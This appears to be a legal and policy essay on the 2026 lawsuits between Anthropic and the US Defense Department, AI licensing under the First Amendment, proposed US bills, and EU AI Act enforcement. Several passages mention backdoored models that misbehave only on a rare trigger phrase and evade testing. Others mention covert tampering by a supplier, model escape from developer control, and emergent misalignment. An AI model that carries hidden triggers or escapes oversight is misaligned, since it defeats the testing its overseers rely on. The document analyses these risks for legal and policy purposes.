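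Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, said the company cannot see the department's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model after delivery. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department can test and refuse. The government never contradicted him. On 17 March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government was saying real-time access was not its "true concern".

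With that claim gone, the remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. Any supplier could do the same with its own model, and the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than other "black box" models. If every model is equally opaque, opacity cannot explain why the department excluded one supplier, which is the same problem the rival product raised in the earlier example. The government needed a reason that applied only to Anthropic, and it said it no longer trusted the company.

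The administrative record did not discuss testing, and Lin cites no result from any test of Claude. The court's information about testing came from Ramasamy. Before each new version goes into use, the department and outside cloud providers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The department therefore presumably had results for the version it was using, but neither the memo nor the designation relied on any. The department had also begun auditing its Anthropic software for tampering, and by August it had not claimed to have found any.

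Lin held only that the government had offered no evidence that tests would miss a hidden flaw, not that tests would catch every one. The government might have been able to offer such evidence. An expert could have explained to the court that a model trained to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase could pass thousands of realistic tasks. But that argument applies to every supplier's models, so the court would still have had to consider whether this supplier could be trusted.

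### The statute and its procedures

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition because they gave the company a veto over operations. Lin disagreed, because the statute is aimed at covert acts and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Congress passed the statute out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code. Even giving the department's predictions the greatest possible deference, she found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage.

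The department had also skipped steps that the law required. As under section 4713, the Secretary must first rule out less intrusive measures in writing. He must tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth stated that conclusion, but his six identical letters to the committees discussed no alternatives. A regulation also requires a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael did it instead and said that a reorganisation had given his office the task, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulation.

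These failures also made the designation arbitrary and capricious under State Farm. The explanation contradicted the evidence, and the department apparently ignored alternatives that Congress told it to consider. A better memo could have fixed some of these defects but not the mismatch with the statute, so the department cannot designate Anthropic again under section 3252 for the same conduct just by writing a longer explanation.

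### Pretext

The designation was also unlawful because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. The leading case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), concerned the census rather than AI. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that Ross had wanted the question well before that, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The US Supreme Court held that the evidence could have supported a decision to ask the question, but it still sent the matter back, by five votes to four, because the voting-rights explanation was contrived.

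The rule is narrow. Officials may start with a strong preference and have unstated political motives, and a judge normally may not question them about their thinking. Ross lost because his explanation did not fit the rest of the record.

Lin saw a similar mismatch in the Pentagon's case. Hegseth ordered the designation, and the supporting analysis followed the next working day. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the US Supreme Court let an official begin a review with a preference, but officials in that case had spent six weeks on the review. The Pentagon's reasons had also changed during the lawsuit.

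Some of the evidence came from outside the administrative record. On 24 February, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said they were "very close here". Judges may consider such evidence when there are signs of bad faith, but Lin said she did not need the email to reach her conclusion.

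The email strongly suggests that Michael did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur, but it is weaker evidence of his real motive. A department that wanted the company to sign might use a designation to pressure it, even if it cared nothing about Amodei's public remarks. That motive would not matter under the APA, because the stated reason would still be false. To prove retaliation, however, Anthropic also had to show the real reason.

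A more careful official could have avoided most of this by making no public statements and spending six weeks on the paperwork. The pretext rule also has legal limits. It comes from the APA's requirement of reasoned decisions. Congress has exempted export orders such as the one against Fable 5 from that requirement, so the rule does not cover them. The APA also does not apply to the President, which helps explain why the US Supreme Court was less suspicious in Trump v. Hawaii, a year before the census case.

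### Speech and the missing hearing

On constitutional claims, a court can consider evidence that was never in the agency's file. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a substantial motive for them. The burden then shifted to the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not just that it could have.

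The direct evidence of motive was unusually strong. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's rhetoric in his announcement, and Michael's memo treated the company's hostility in the press as part of the risk. The government answered that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term would have been enough by itself. But the usage limits had been in place for two years, and during that time the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin also reasoned that if Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, as the government argued, then signing the contract would not have removed the danger. This proves less than she suggested, because signing would at least have given the department some reason to trust the company.

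On due process, Lin reasoned that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work like anyone else. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company the Defense Department had listed as a Chinese military company. That decision requires the government to give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing before applying such a label, unless the government shows a particular need for speed.

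Lin found no such need here. The department decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have waited for Anthropic's reply before acting on its fears about future versions. It could not argue that secrecy prevented a hearing, because it had filed the whole record on the public docket. A reply might also have changed the result, since the memo's main claim misstated how the technology works. Developers usually know more about their models than an agency does, and a technical error is easier to correct before an official has publicly committed to a decision.

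### Operational judgments and punishment

Lin's two rulings suggest that judges should defer to the department's choice of tools for military operations, but not to penalties that have little to do with operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which blocked the measures in March, gives examples of what the February orders would have done. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company with a Claude chatbot for customer service could not have worked for the military.

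The government hardly defended that last restriction. At the March hearing, its lawyer agreed that he knew of no statute authorising it and that it had no legal effect. When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, he said, "I don't know." The government still refused to agree to an injunction against it.

The government's main reply is that trust in a supplier is itself a security judgment. A buyer cannot fully inspect an AI model, so it has to rely partly on the supplier's good faith. Anthropic said that removing its limits would contradict its deeply held values, and a company with such strong convictions might build them into the next version without telling anyone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but argued that she had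 given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The government can also cite Department of the Navy v. Egan, which protected a similar judgment about whether to trust someone.

Lin replied that months of polite negotiation, and repeated offers to help the department change suppliers, gave no reason to expect sabotage. Lin reasoned that if a company became an adversary by refusing a contract term and asking awkward questions, the limits in section 3252 would mean nothing. This reading of the statute is convincing, but it does not show that the department was wrong to distrust Anthropic. A buyer does not need evidence of sabotage to prefer another supplier, and everyone in the case agreed that the department was free to act on its distrust by ending its own use of Claude.

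The line is harder to draw for subcontractors, because the department might have good reason to keep Claude out of a weapons system that another company builds. The government made this argument in court, but Michael's memo had not mentioned it. Lin added that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and cited a ban on subcontracts above $45,000 with debarred companies. That example gives her point limited support, because the ban applies only once the government has begun or completed steps to exclude a company, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude.

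### From the March injunction to the appeals

In March, Anthropic had to show only that it would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The government had not yet certified its administrative record, and Anthropic first saw Michael's memo a week before the hearing, when the government filed it in court. The government's lawyer said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the department's consent. He also agreed that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national-security system. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because such code would be an obvious place to hide a flaw.

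By August, the government had had five more months to find evidence. Lin made the injunction permanent and set aside the designation, but she rejected Anthropic's claims against agencies that had taken no part and its claim that Trump's order exceeded the President's powers.

The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit case was over, and the appeal was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Such an appeal usually becomes moot once a final judgment replaces the temporary order, so the government would have to appeal the August judgment separately. The Clearinghouse's 19 October summary mentions no appeal of that judgment, though the government normally has 60 days to file and that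 period had not quite ended. National Law Review also reported no further action in the California case after the permanent injunction.

Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic had limited practical effect, because the exclusion under section 4713 still keeps Claude out of defence work. Her decision does not bind other judges, while the D.C. Circuit's binds trial judges in Washington, where companies often sue federal agencies.

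### Where the two courts disagree

| Question | Lin, on section 3252 and the February orders | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the definition of risk require hostile or subversive conduct? | Yes | No |
| Did the department justify rejecting milder measures? | No, it only stated the conclusion | Yes, reviewing each system would be slow, costly and uncertain |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes, nothing was urgent | No, the department had a legitimate need to act quickly |
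| Were the procedural failures harmless? | No | Yes |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the action? | Yes | No |

Most of the first difference comes from the statutes' wording, which is "subvert" in section 3252 and "manipulate" in section 4713. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported, because its statute did not require a bad motive. But the wording did not force the majority's result, since Henderson, in dissent, read "manipulate" about as narrowly as Lin read "subvert".

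The two courts' views of the technology also conflict less than they appear to. Lin asked whether Anthropic might sabotage Claude and found no basis for believing it would. Katsas asked whether Anthropic might make Claude refuse tasks the department considered necessary, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Even if Anthropic cannot change a model after delivery, the model will still refuse what it was trained to refuse.

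The statutes' requirements on milder measures are almost the same, so their wording does not explain the different answers, but the records might. The department reconsidered the section 4713 exclusion and confirmed it in June, so it had a second chance to record why the alternatives would not work. If the majority took its reasons from that second decision, it respected the rule against late reasons, but Lin would have rejected reasons taken from the government's briefs.

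The disagreement about a hearing is a real conflict. Section 4713's exception for urgent cases does not explain it. A statute cannot remove a constitutional right, and Hegseth made both designations on the same day, for the same product. The D.C. Circuit's own decision about Hesai supports Lin here.

The courts also drew opposite conclusions from Hegseth's resolve to exclude Anthropic. The majority thought earlier process would not have changed his decision. Lin, responding to a similar argument, said a Secretary committed to a course of action might still change his mind if he had better information. The failures in the two cases were not identical, since those in Lin's case included the missing explanation to Congress and the risk assessment by the wrong official. But her approach gives even a determined official a reason to follow the procedure.

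The breadth of the February orders explains only part of the disagreement on speech, because Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation, which the same Secretary issued on the same day as the section 4713 exclusion. The majority stressed that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, while Lin stressed that it had tolerated the usage limits for two years. Both points are true, but they do little to settle the disagreement, because the contract dispute and the public argument developed within a few months of each other. The burden of proof can decide such a case. Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and the government could not produce any document from before the dispute became public that treated the company as a supply-chain risk.

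## The case for making the government prove the danger

Judge Lin put the burden on the government only after Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. A developer with no evidence of retaliation would want the same rule, so that a refusal fails whenever the evidence of danger is weak. It could argue in court that releasing a model is speech, because the government normally has to justify restrictions on speech. Or it could ask Congress to write the burden into a statute, as some pending bills would partly do. No US court appears to have ruled on whether a ban on releasing an AI model violates the First Amendment, so most of the relevant speech cases are about films, encryption and social media.

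### Films and encryption

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before publication. US judges presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court let two newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

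Judges accept licensing more readily than an outright ban, provided the scheme protects applicants. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it and was convicted, even though the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The US Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the law gave exhibitors too little protection when the board wrongly refused a film. The exhibitor had to start the court case, and in the only reported example the appeals had taken six months.

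Under *Freedman*, the censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film. The censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and the court must decide promptly. Until then, officials may only preserve the status quo, which for a new film means the public waits a little longer to see it.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, but export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that the code was expression, because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas. The licensing scheme failed the *Freedman* test because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and offered applicants no court review. The Ninth Circuit then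 withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did.

*Bernstein* is therefore not a precedent. Its reasoning would still be a problem for the Commerce Department, because the June 2026 order had no deadline either, and the export statute rules out most court review. Other appeals courts have accepted that source code can be speech, but their rulings have helped programmers less. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order was aimed at what the program did and not at the information it conveyed to a reader.

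### Whether a model is speech

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) applied these cases to the licensing of AI models. They are sympathetic to licensing and wanted to help lawmakers draft rules that would survive in court. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers use to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them. They doubt it protects a model's weights, because nobody can express an idea by discussing trillions of numbers one at a time. They consider weights closer to object code.

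The *Bernstein* panel left open whether object code is protected, so it is a misreading to say the panel denied it protection. The argument that weights are not speech because people cannot read them is also weaker than it looks. A digital film is an unreadable string of numbers too, and a government that banned the file would be restricting speech. A court would have to ask what the weights convey when a computer runs them, so whether the weights are protected probably depends on whether the model's answers are.

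Mark and Scher argue that those answers are protected as the amplified speech of the person using the model, not as the model's own speech. Readers' rights are also protected. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. A federal trial judge in Florida was more cautious in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), one of the few AI rulings on the subject. A mother had sued a chatbot company after her teenage son had long conversations with its chatbot and killed himself. The judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The case was a claim for damages, and the ruling does not bind other judges.

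If the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an approval requirement as an administrative prior restraint. The requirement would be lawful if it had clear criteria, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify a refusal. The government could avoid some of these conditions by showing that its rule is content-neutral, meaning it does not depend on the subject or viewpoint of the speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), for example, the US Supreme Court held that a city need not follow *Freedman* when it issues permits for large events in parks, though it still needs adequate standards.

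A safety test that checks whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen clearly depends on what the model says. Mark and Scher reply that the test's purpose is to prevent dangerous conduct, but they concede that requiring it could accidentally change lawful speech. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code sometimes makes it give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code, and safety training might also have side effects. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying only which dangerous answers the public must not receive. The developer could then use an external filter and leave the model's other answers mostly alone.

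Even a successful speech claim might not put the burden of proof on the government. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sex shops and adult cinemas, three justices in the majority thought the city did not have to start the court case or carry the burden of proof. They reasoned that city officials were not judging particular films and that the businesses had enough at stake to sue for themselves. An AI developer has far more at stake than a cinema but may still not sue, as Anthropic did not when it lost worldwide sales of two models in June 2026.

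### How far TikTok helps the government

The government's best answer is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had made it illegal for American companies to distribute or host TikTok, a video app with about 170 million US users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, and it applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary.

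The government feared that China would use the app to collect sensitive data about Americans, and TikTok objected that this was speculation. The justices replied that Congress may act on reasonable forecasts when complete evidence is unavailable, and they gave the government's security judgment substantial respect, as the Court had in *Humanitarian Law Project*. So even where the First Amendment formally requires the government to justify its action, a well-supported prediction may be enough. Unlike *Bernstein*, this decision binds every court in the country.

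The justices stressed, though, that the TikTok decision was narrow. The fear about data had nothing to do with what anyone said on TikTok. A refusal based on a model's weapons advice would depend on the content of its answers, so it would probably face the more demanding test from Humanitarian Law Project. TikTok is a closer precedent for a restriction meant to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, or to stop a model from breaking into computers by itself. The Court was also reviewing an Act of Congress that gave the owner 270 days to sell, and a court might defer less to one official's letter that takes effect in 90 minutes.

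Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, whether a model's answers are speech and, if so, whose, or whether a safety test is content-neutral. A developer could win on all of these points and still face a judge who defers to the government's forecast of danger. The wording of a statute would protect the developer much more reliably.

### What the bills would require

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine each laboratory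 periodically. If they found such a risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused that much damage or widespread deaths. The government would therefore nearly always have to prove a risk of harm that had not yet happened.

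The table compares the draft with the three main bills in Congress. The FRONTIER column follows the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the MONITOR and SAFE AI columns follow the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. A dash means that neither those sources nor CNA or Baker Botts give the term.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
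|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default during a dispute | Model stays available unless a judge halts it | Order applies as soon as the developer receives it | Model stays unreleased until approved | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Burden of proof | Commerce, in court | Commerce at its own hearing, developer in court | – | – |
| Standard | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass harm | "Adequate evidence" of imminent catastrophic risk | – | – |
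| Court | Federal district court in Washington | Federal district court in Washington | – | – |
| Deadline | Evaluators report within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | Commerce decides within 30 days of a hearing request, and a provisional order lapses after at most 45 days | – | – |
| Interim relief | – | Suing does not pause the order, but a judge may stay a final order | – | – |

Anthropic's draft is the closest to *Freedman*, because the government has to go to court and the model stays available if the government fails to persuade the judge. The MONITOR Act is the furthest from it, because a developer that hears nothing has to wait. Drug licensing has the same default, and there the applicant has to prove its case. The MONITOR Act might well work in a similar way, but Congress could require approval and still make officials prove the danger whenever they refuse. Congress could also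 limit the waiting time, as the proposed American AI Security Act would.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills in Congress. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. The testing would indirectly make the government's burden of proof easier to meet, because officials who have tested a model from the inside can prove a danger much more easily than officials who read about it in a rival company's report.

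Some lawmakers would not require proof about any particular model. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had established safeguards. A developer could argue only that the ban did not cover its work or was unconstitutional, so evidence that its model was safe would not help.

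None of these bills is close to becoming law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ten days later, she had not released the full text.

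### The small print of the FRONTIER Act

How hard it is to meet the burden of proof in the July text depends on how the text defines its terms. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so "imminent" describes the risk and not the harm. The Secretary would have to show that a serious risk exists now, but not that anyone is likely to die soon. This is easier to prove than imminent harm, and it suits a danger that depends on when an attacker decides to act.

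Before making a provisional order, the Secretary would have to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Before a final order, the Secretary would have to make a written finding with reasons. If the department had published relevant testing methods, it would also have to apply them to the model first. This duty is useful, but a department that published no methods would not have to test anything.

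The bill would also make it hard to get a model back quickly. The district court would have to set a timetable within ten days of a lawsuit, but it could not suspend a final order, even temporarily, unless it determined that the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A judge considering a temporary stay usually asks whether the challenger is likely to win, not whether it has already shown that the decision is unlawful.

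In the earlier example, a regulator refused a model that gave dangerous instructions in 3% of one set of tests, and the developer's best evidence was that a model already on sale did the same. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk weakens that argument. It excludes information that people can get in a substantially similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as Claude). The developer could rely on this exclusion by citing a textbook, but not by citing a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion also suggests that Congress would not want developers to justify one dangerous model by pointing to another.

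Under Anthropic's draft, the same regulator would need a court order, and the model would stay on sale until a court granted one. Six dangerous answers in 200 attempts would show that the model can help an attacker. To show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 casualties, the regulator would also have to explain what the instructions could be used for and who was likely to use them.

### The argument over Anthropic's draft

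Safety advocates attacked the draft within hours. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would give that explanation no deference. He added that the draft requires the court to consider the harm to the developer but includes nothing to weigh against it.

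The requirement to rule out alternatives is the more serious obstacle. The Pentagon had to meet a similar condition when it excluded Anthropic under section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit majority accepted its reasons fairly readily. Without deference, a developer's lawyers could keep proposing extra filters and ask the government to prove that each would fail. The instruction to consider the developer's losses probably matters less, because a judge who has found an imminent risk of mass casualties is unlikely to give more weight to a company's revenue.

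Anthropic has a serious argument for limiting the emergency power, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but understands why someone who takes safety seriously might set such a limit. Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about abuse, because the government had used two procurement statutes and an export law against it in four months. The limit also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so the draft is poor evidence of what the company thinks safety requires.

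Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the company wants courts to act quickly in an emergency and that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his response at length. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to revise the bill. Cimino committed to changing the part that overrides state law, but he offered only to keep talking about blocking models.

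The part about state law also affects who can go to court. According to Mowshowitz, eight states are suing OpenAI and have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. Like other plaintiffs, those states have to prove their case before they can stop the testing. Calvin read the draft as preventing states from enforcing judicial orders that suspend a model. If he is right, the draft would take the power to seek a halt away from states, which already carry the burden of proof, and leave it with a single federal department.

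### Emergency orders that expire

Several people who opposed the June 2026 shutdown wanted the government to keep an emergency power but justify using it. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, asked for a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. Mozilla had used an early version of Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in a single Firefox release.

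He also argued that similar hacking abilities were available elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten attempts, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in three. One extra success in ten attempts is very weak evidence of which model is more dangerous, and the order covered a later model, Mythos 5. But if the government had to prove that restricting one model would reduce the danger, it would need to address results like these.

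In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposed procedures and deadlines for meeting such demands. A new statutory agency would routinely review advanced models for 30 days before release. If somebody reported an acute threat, the agency would conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. It would have to get independent validation of the threat and publish a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout, orders would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts would review the result.

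The remedy would depend on the problem. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards could justify restricted access. This part of the plan would probably have made the most difference in June. The shutdown lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit might not have ended it sooner. But if officials had first had to check Amazon's report and choose the mildest adequate response, they might never have switched off both models worldwide.

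Seventy-two hours may be too short to assess an advanced model. Rasser answers that the agency would only need to check a specific claim against results it already had from the routine review. The existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that this is feasible for models from companies that cooperate. It would be much harder for a model the agency had never seen. The centre also has only about 30 staff, and an overstretched agency might miss its deadline on a dangerous model, which would then return to the market by default.

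### If proof comes too late

The best objection to putting the burden on the government is that the proof may not exist until after a disaster. Even when there is evidence, an attacker may need only an afternoon to act, far less time than the weeks a judge may need to understand it. Cimino compared the draft to the way US law handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary hazards, whereas a mistake with an advanced model could be permanent, so the government should halt the model first and argue later. He added that the evaluator, whom the laboratory chooses, would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

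Courts can act faster than this objection assumes. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the government asks a federal judge to stop an imminent danger, and the judge can order a halt for up to five days without hearing from the employer. Federal judges can issue similar temporary orders in other emergencies, sometimes within hours. Requiring officials to ask a judge need not cause much delay if they already have evidence. However, the 72-hour period in Anthropic's draft starts only when evaluators finish an assessment, which could take weeks, so delay is more likely to come before the case reaches court.

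Congress can also let the government stop a model immediately but require it to prove the danger within weeks. *Freedman* itself allows a short restraint before the court decides. The case for a brief automatic pause is strongest when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. It is weaker for a hosted model that customers already use, since a pause disrupts their work.

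A low legal threshold, such as the 1% chance in the earlier calculation, would address much of the worry about irreversible harm. Officials would still have to prove that the danger exceeded that threshold, using tests, expert evidence and information about likely attackers. Estimates of such small probabilities will often be rough, so a judge would have to accept some uncertainty, as the justices did in TikTok.

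A harder objection to answer is that the developer has the model, the usage logs and the staff who understand the safeguards. A government without access to them could lose its case even if the model was dangerous. Making the developer prove safety would solve that problem but create another, because no set of tests can rule out every dangerous use, and a hostile official could always ask for another test.

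A fairer approach would require the government to produce credible evidence of a specific danger, and the developer to give the government enough access to check for one. A developer that refused access would lose the benefit of the doubt, much as Shaputis did when he refused to be interviewed. If the government's evidence withstood scrutiny, the developer would have to show that its safeguards dealt with the danger, since it knows them best. The government would still have to persuade the decision-maker on the evidence as a whole, and would lose if that evidence was evenly balanced.

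That last rule matters only if the person deciding is independent. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would hold the hearing, and a court would review the decision deferentially. Officials who had already announced that a model was dangerous would be judging whether they had proved it. An independent hearing officer, or a judge who decided the disputed facts afresh when the order came up for renewal, would make it much harder for the government to win on weak evidence.

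## The European approach: precaution, checked by proportionality

The European Union's AI Act already gives regulators much of the access to models that such a scheme would need, but it doesn't provide an independent decision-maker. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can question developers, test their models and decide what action to take, so developers rely mainly on the EU courts for protection. These courts have long let officials act before a danger is certain, provided that the evidence shows more than a hypothetical risk and the measure is proportionate. The courts developed these rules in cases about animal feed, mergers and sanctions. No EU court appears to have applied them yet to a restriction on an AI model under the Act.

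### What the Commission can do to a model

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act currently lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's written answers do not show whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Office may also investigate a "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model and its source code, but it must give reasons and set a deadline when it demands access.

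*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its ordinary duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It sets an explicit evidence threshold only for measures to reduce a risk, which require an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, it requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would argue that a drafting accident should not make a recall easier to justify than a risk-reduction measure. A court would probably agree, because proportionality normally demands more justification for a harsher measure.

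These requests have legal force. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if a developer intentionally or negligently fails to comply. Whether a company can challenge a measure in the EU courts depends on the measure's legal effects, not its name, so a developer could probably sue as soon as it received the request. By contrast, no penalty backed the US officials' request that OpenAI stagger a release.

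The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department ended in a similar agreement, but the Act gives such agreements a legal form.

### National bans and the 2026 amendments

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out a separate power that national regulators have over AI systems, such as a finished app or device. A regulator with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the regulator gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company fails to act adequately, the regulator must provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other national regulators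 and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified, although the company keeps its procedural rights.

Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it currently has fewer uses than its wording suggests. The amendments that took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) did not change Articles 79, 92, 93 and 101, but they postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, a national regulator can rely mainly on the prohibitions and the transparency rules. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have covered systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

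The amendments also gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, so the Office, rather than a national regulator, would normally act against the ChatGPT or Claude app. Before it finds a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give the company access to the file, except for confidential information and officials' internal documents.

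### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has not announced an Article 92 evaluation or an Article 93 request. It sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of questions, one about safety and one, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data.

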